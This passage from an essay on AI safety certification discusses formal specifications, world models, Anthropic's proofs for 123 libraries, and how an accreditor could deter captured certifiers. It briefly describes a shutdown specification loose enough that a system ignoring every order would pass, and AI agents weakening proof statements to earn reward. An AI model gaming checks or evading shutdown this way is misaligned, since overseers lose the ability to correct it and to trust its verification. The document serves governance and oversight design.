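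A safety specification could fail in the same way. Suppose it requires an AI system to stop within one second of a valid shutdown order, but defines "valid" so narrowly that no real order qualifies. A system that ignored every order would meet the specification. The developer could benefit from this definition much as Microsoft benefited from having Windows NT evaluated for workstations without disks.

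Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including statements with conditions that nothing could meet. Honest error is therefore a good explanation for any one weak specification. If the cause were capture, the gaps would appear mostly where the developer's system was weakest and would remain after someone pointed them out.

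The temptation to leave gaps may also grow as AI does more of the work. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. A certifier who wants repeat business has a similar incentive to accept the weakened statement. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specifications are, but readers can check the algebra.

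Specifications are much shorter than proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, describes how AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the specifications and descriptions in about 260 hours. That is feasible for an accreditor, who does not need to read the proofs, which would take more than 30 working years.

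A second team could check a specification by writing its own version from the same plain-language requirement, without seeing the original. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Each difference would give the accreditor a concrete question to settle, such as whether a particular order counts as valid. People would still have to read the results, because in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

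The accreditor would also have to decide who writes the requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. If developers wrote the requirement, it would have the same weakness as a Common Criteria security target. Public deliberation would be slower. A legislature could hardly write the mathematics, but it could settle the requirement in plain language and leave the translation to specialists.

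### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A recent software project shows how much the scope of a proof matters. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the limits of these proofs.

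Anthropic derived the specifications from 239 existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Each specification was a formal statement that the program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. The world model consisted of a RISC-V processor, the relevant behaviour of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. In this model, each program did one thing at a time. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

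These are strong results, because a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed.

But the proofs do not show that the libraries are free of bugs. A library that opened the wrong part of a file without crashing could still satisfy its specification, and the proofs do not cover functions that none of the 239 tests reached. Where Claude had to repair the code first, people who run the old version have no guarantee. The proofs also apply only to RISC-V machine code, and compilers produce different code for other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*,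 notes that x86 is harder to model but much more widely used.

Anthropic had less control over the specifications than a Common Criteria vendor has over a security target, because the tests already existed. But it chose which tests to attempt, so an outsider would want to know how many attempts failed. Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, along with proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them. This makes failed attempts easier to see than under the Common Criteria.

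### World models and stale assumptions

Engineers designed the processor in Anthropic's world model, and the processor's manual describes what each instruction should do. Nobody has written a comparable manual for patients, financial markets or ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, a developer relies on a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that engineers may be unable to build accurate models by hand for systems that deal with people or the world economy.

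Somebody must then judge whether the model is accurate enough, and a great deal can depend on that judgement. Suppose the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI system takes n steps. By Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation, a flawless proof then guarantees safe behaviour only with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee over 1,000 steps is about 90% if ε is 0.01% and about 37% if ε is 0.1%. One trial of 1,000 steps without an error would not settle which value of ε is right, because a trial would be error-free about 90% of the time at the lower value and 37% of the time at the higher one.

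A captured certifier could approve a world model by accepting the more optimistic of two defensible numbers. Banks benefited from the same kind of choice when rating agencies assumed low correlations between mortgage defaults. In both cases, there is little data on the rare event that matters, and honest experts can disagree widely. This makes a world model more vulnerable to capture than a specification, which people can at least read and compare with what they wanted.

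World models can also go out of date, as Boeing's failure analysis of MCAS did after the redesign. AI systems may change the conditions in which they operate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on the drivers' earlier behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models by pointing out that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, and it matters for accreditation because an accreditor cannot compare unwritten judgements that a system "seems safe". With a model, the accreditor could ask a second team to estimate ε without seeing the first estimate, then compare the two, as Griffin and Tang compared the two teams at one rating agency. If the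 certifier's team were consistently more optimistic, particularly for large developers, that would be a warning.

### How many certificates to re-examine

A certifier that cares only about money will stay strict if g < pL, where g is what it earns from a lenient verdict, p is the chance of exposure, and L is what exposure would cost it. An accreditor can use this inequality to estimate roughly how many certificates it should back-check. If g is $2 million and L is $30 million, p must exceed 2/30, or about 6.7%.

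A back-check will not expose every lenient verdict it examines. If s is the share of certificates that the accreditor re-examines and d is the chance that a re-examination exposes leniency, then p = s × d, and the accreditor needs

s > g / (dL)

If back-checks catch half of the lenient verdicts they examine, the accreditor must re-examine more than 13.3% of certificates. The table applies the same formula to the three components. The detection rates are guesses, but their order reflects how easily a second team can repeat the work.

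| What the back-check examines | Chance of exposing a lenient verdict | Share to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Nearly 100% | More than 6.7% |
| A specification | 50% | More than 13.3% |
| A world model with fairly good data | 20% | More than 33.3% |
| A world model with very thin data | 5% | Impossible, since it would exceed 100% |

In the last row, the certifier would profit from leniency even if the accreditor re-examined everything. The accreditor would have to either reduce g, for example by no longer letting the developer choose the certifier, or refuse to certify systems that depend on such a model.

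Back-checks can also be wrong. Suppose they condemn 5% of the honest verdicts they examine. Honest certifiers then face some risk too, so deterrence depends on how much more often back-checks condemn lenient verdicts than honest ones. The share of verdicts to re-examine rises to 14.8%, and each honest certificate costs the certifier about $220,000 in expected losses. Certifiers would pass that cost on in their fees or protect themselves by rejecting good systems.

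L cannot exceed what the certifier has to lose. A small firm worth $10 million cannot lose $30 million, so the accreditor would have to re-examine 40% of its certificates instead of 13.3%, assuming back-checks catch half of the lenient verdicts they examine. This is a reason to require certifiers to hold some capital, although such a requirement would keep out small specialists.

There may also be too few certificates for sampling to reveal much. If a certifier issued six a year, fewer than one would be re-examined each year on average, and measuring the certifier's bias could take many years. But with so few, the accreditor could re-examine every certificate. If each re-examination cost $1 million, each would be 0.02% of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $5 billion.

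### What an accreditor could require

The accreditor could assign reviewers at random to each specification and world model, as in the Gujarat trial, so that developers could not choose lenient reviewers. Proof checks would not need assigned reviewers. The main drawback would be the time new reviewers need to learn a system. With longer assignments, reviewers would have to do this less often, but they and the developers would also have more time to become friends.

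Developers could pay reviewers through a common fund, as in Gujarat, with each developer contributing according to its size. This would make certification more expensive and require back-checks to catch reviewers who did as little as possible for their fee. Developers could still lobby together for smaller contributions, which would leave every reviewer short of money without favouring any one developer.

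Reviewers and the employees who build the world model should be able to contact the accreditor without the developer's permission. Boeing's representatives lacked such access, and their doubts about MCAS stayed inside the company. Direct access also requires the accreditor to have enough staff to answer, which the FAA sometimes lacked. An accreditor that logged each concern and its own response would also have records for checking whether it tended to side with developers.

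A system should need new approval when a change to it affects an assumption behind the old approval. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Software can detect some of these failures. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold on the road and switch to a backup system if they do not.

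Full re-approval after every change would be very expensive for a developer that updates its system each week. The accreditor could rerun the proof automatically for each update and call in human reviewers only when the specification, the world model or a listed assumption changed. The developer should not decide alone which changes need human review, as Boeing in effect did when it redesigned MCAS.

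Each certificate should come with a published statement of its scope, in language that a buyer can follow. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems described this way can still have bugs. For the 123 libraries, a fair statement would name the tests, the size limit and the type of processor. Such a statement might also tell attackers where no guarantee applies, so the accreditor may need to delay publishing some details while developers fix known weaknesses. Buyers need to see the assumptions as well as the verdict. For example, the security evaluation of a network camera assumed that no attacker could reach the camera's network.

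A credible threat of revocation may be the hardest requirement to put into practice, because an authority that depends on a certifier's work, as the FAA depends on Boeing's, can hardly do without it. If a certifier expects to escape punishment half the time it is exposed, L falls from $30 million to $15 million, and the accreditor has to re-examine twice as many certificates.

Smaller penalties would be easier to use. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, and an accreditor could withdraw one endorsement while leaving the others in place. The accreditor could also pay a second team to stay familiar with each important system and take over if the first team lost its accreditation. The second team would cost money even in years when it wasn't needed as a replacement, but it could do back-checks during that time.

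### Captured authorities, scarce experts and slower approval

Public certifiers are not necessarily safer than private ones, because industry can capture public officials too, as the conduct of some FAA managers and of the Office of Thrift Supervision suggests. An accreditor with the power to assign reviewers, set fees and approve world models would be an obvious target for lobbying.

The accreditor can reduce this danger by publishing whatever outsiders can check, particularly proofs and specifications. The people who do the back-checks could also report to another body, such as the legislature's auditor, so that the accreditor does not judge its own decisions. These measures offer much less protection where the world model must stay secret. If a captured accreditor accepted an optimistic model of a confidential system, outsiders might not find out until the system caused harm.

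The shortage of independent experts is a harder problem. A few developers employ many of the people who understand the most capable AI systems, and would also provide most of a specialist certifier's income. Paying certifiers from a common fund would address their financial dependence on developers but not their lack of expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise they need form consortia or subcontract.

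The shortage of independent experts may be less severe for specifications and world models than for AI systems, because many of the questions are not about AI. Biologists can judge whether a list of dangerous DNA sequences is complete, and power engineers can judge a model of an electricity grid. Most of them do not work for AI developers. For questions that only insiders can answer, the accreditor could use them and measure their bias with back-checks. AI reviewers could help, but many of the best come from the same few developers.

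Strict rules could also delay useful systems, as evaluations under the Orange Book did. Proofs no longer have to cause such delays, since Anthropic and Theorem finished their work on the 123 libraries in a few weeks. Specifications and world models would probably take longer, because people have to agree on them. The accreditor could limit the delay by doing most back-checks after approval and requiring them beforehand only where a mistake would be irreversible. It should also count the good systems it rejects, since stricter certifiers are not always more accurate.

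For general-purpose assistants, the delay could be indefinite. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard it would be to formally specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. If a law required such a proof today, developers would have to withdraw their products or find a certifier willing to accept a nearly meaningless specification. Payment terminals passed a Common Criteria profile that may have been impossible to meet, which is a warning about the second outcome. An accreditor would do better to start with narrow systems, such as DNA synthesizers and shutdown mechanisms, for which people can write down what safety means.
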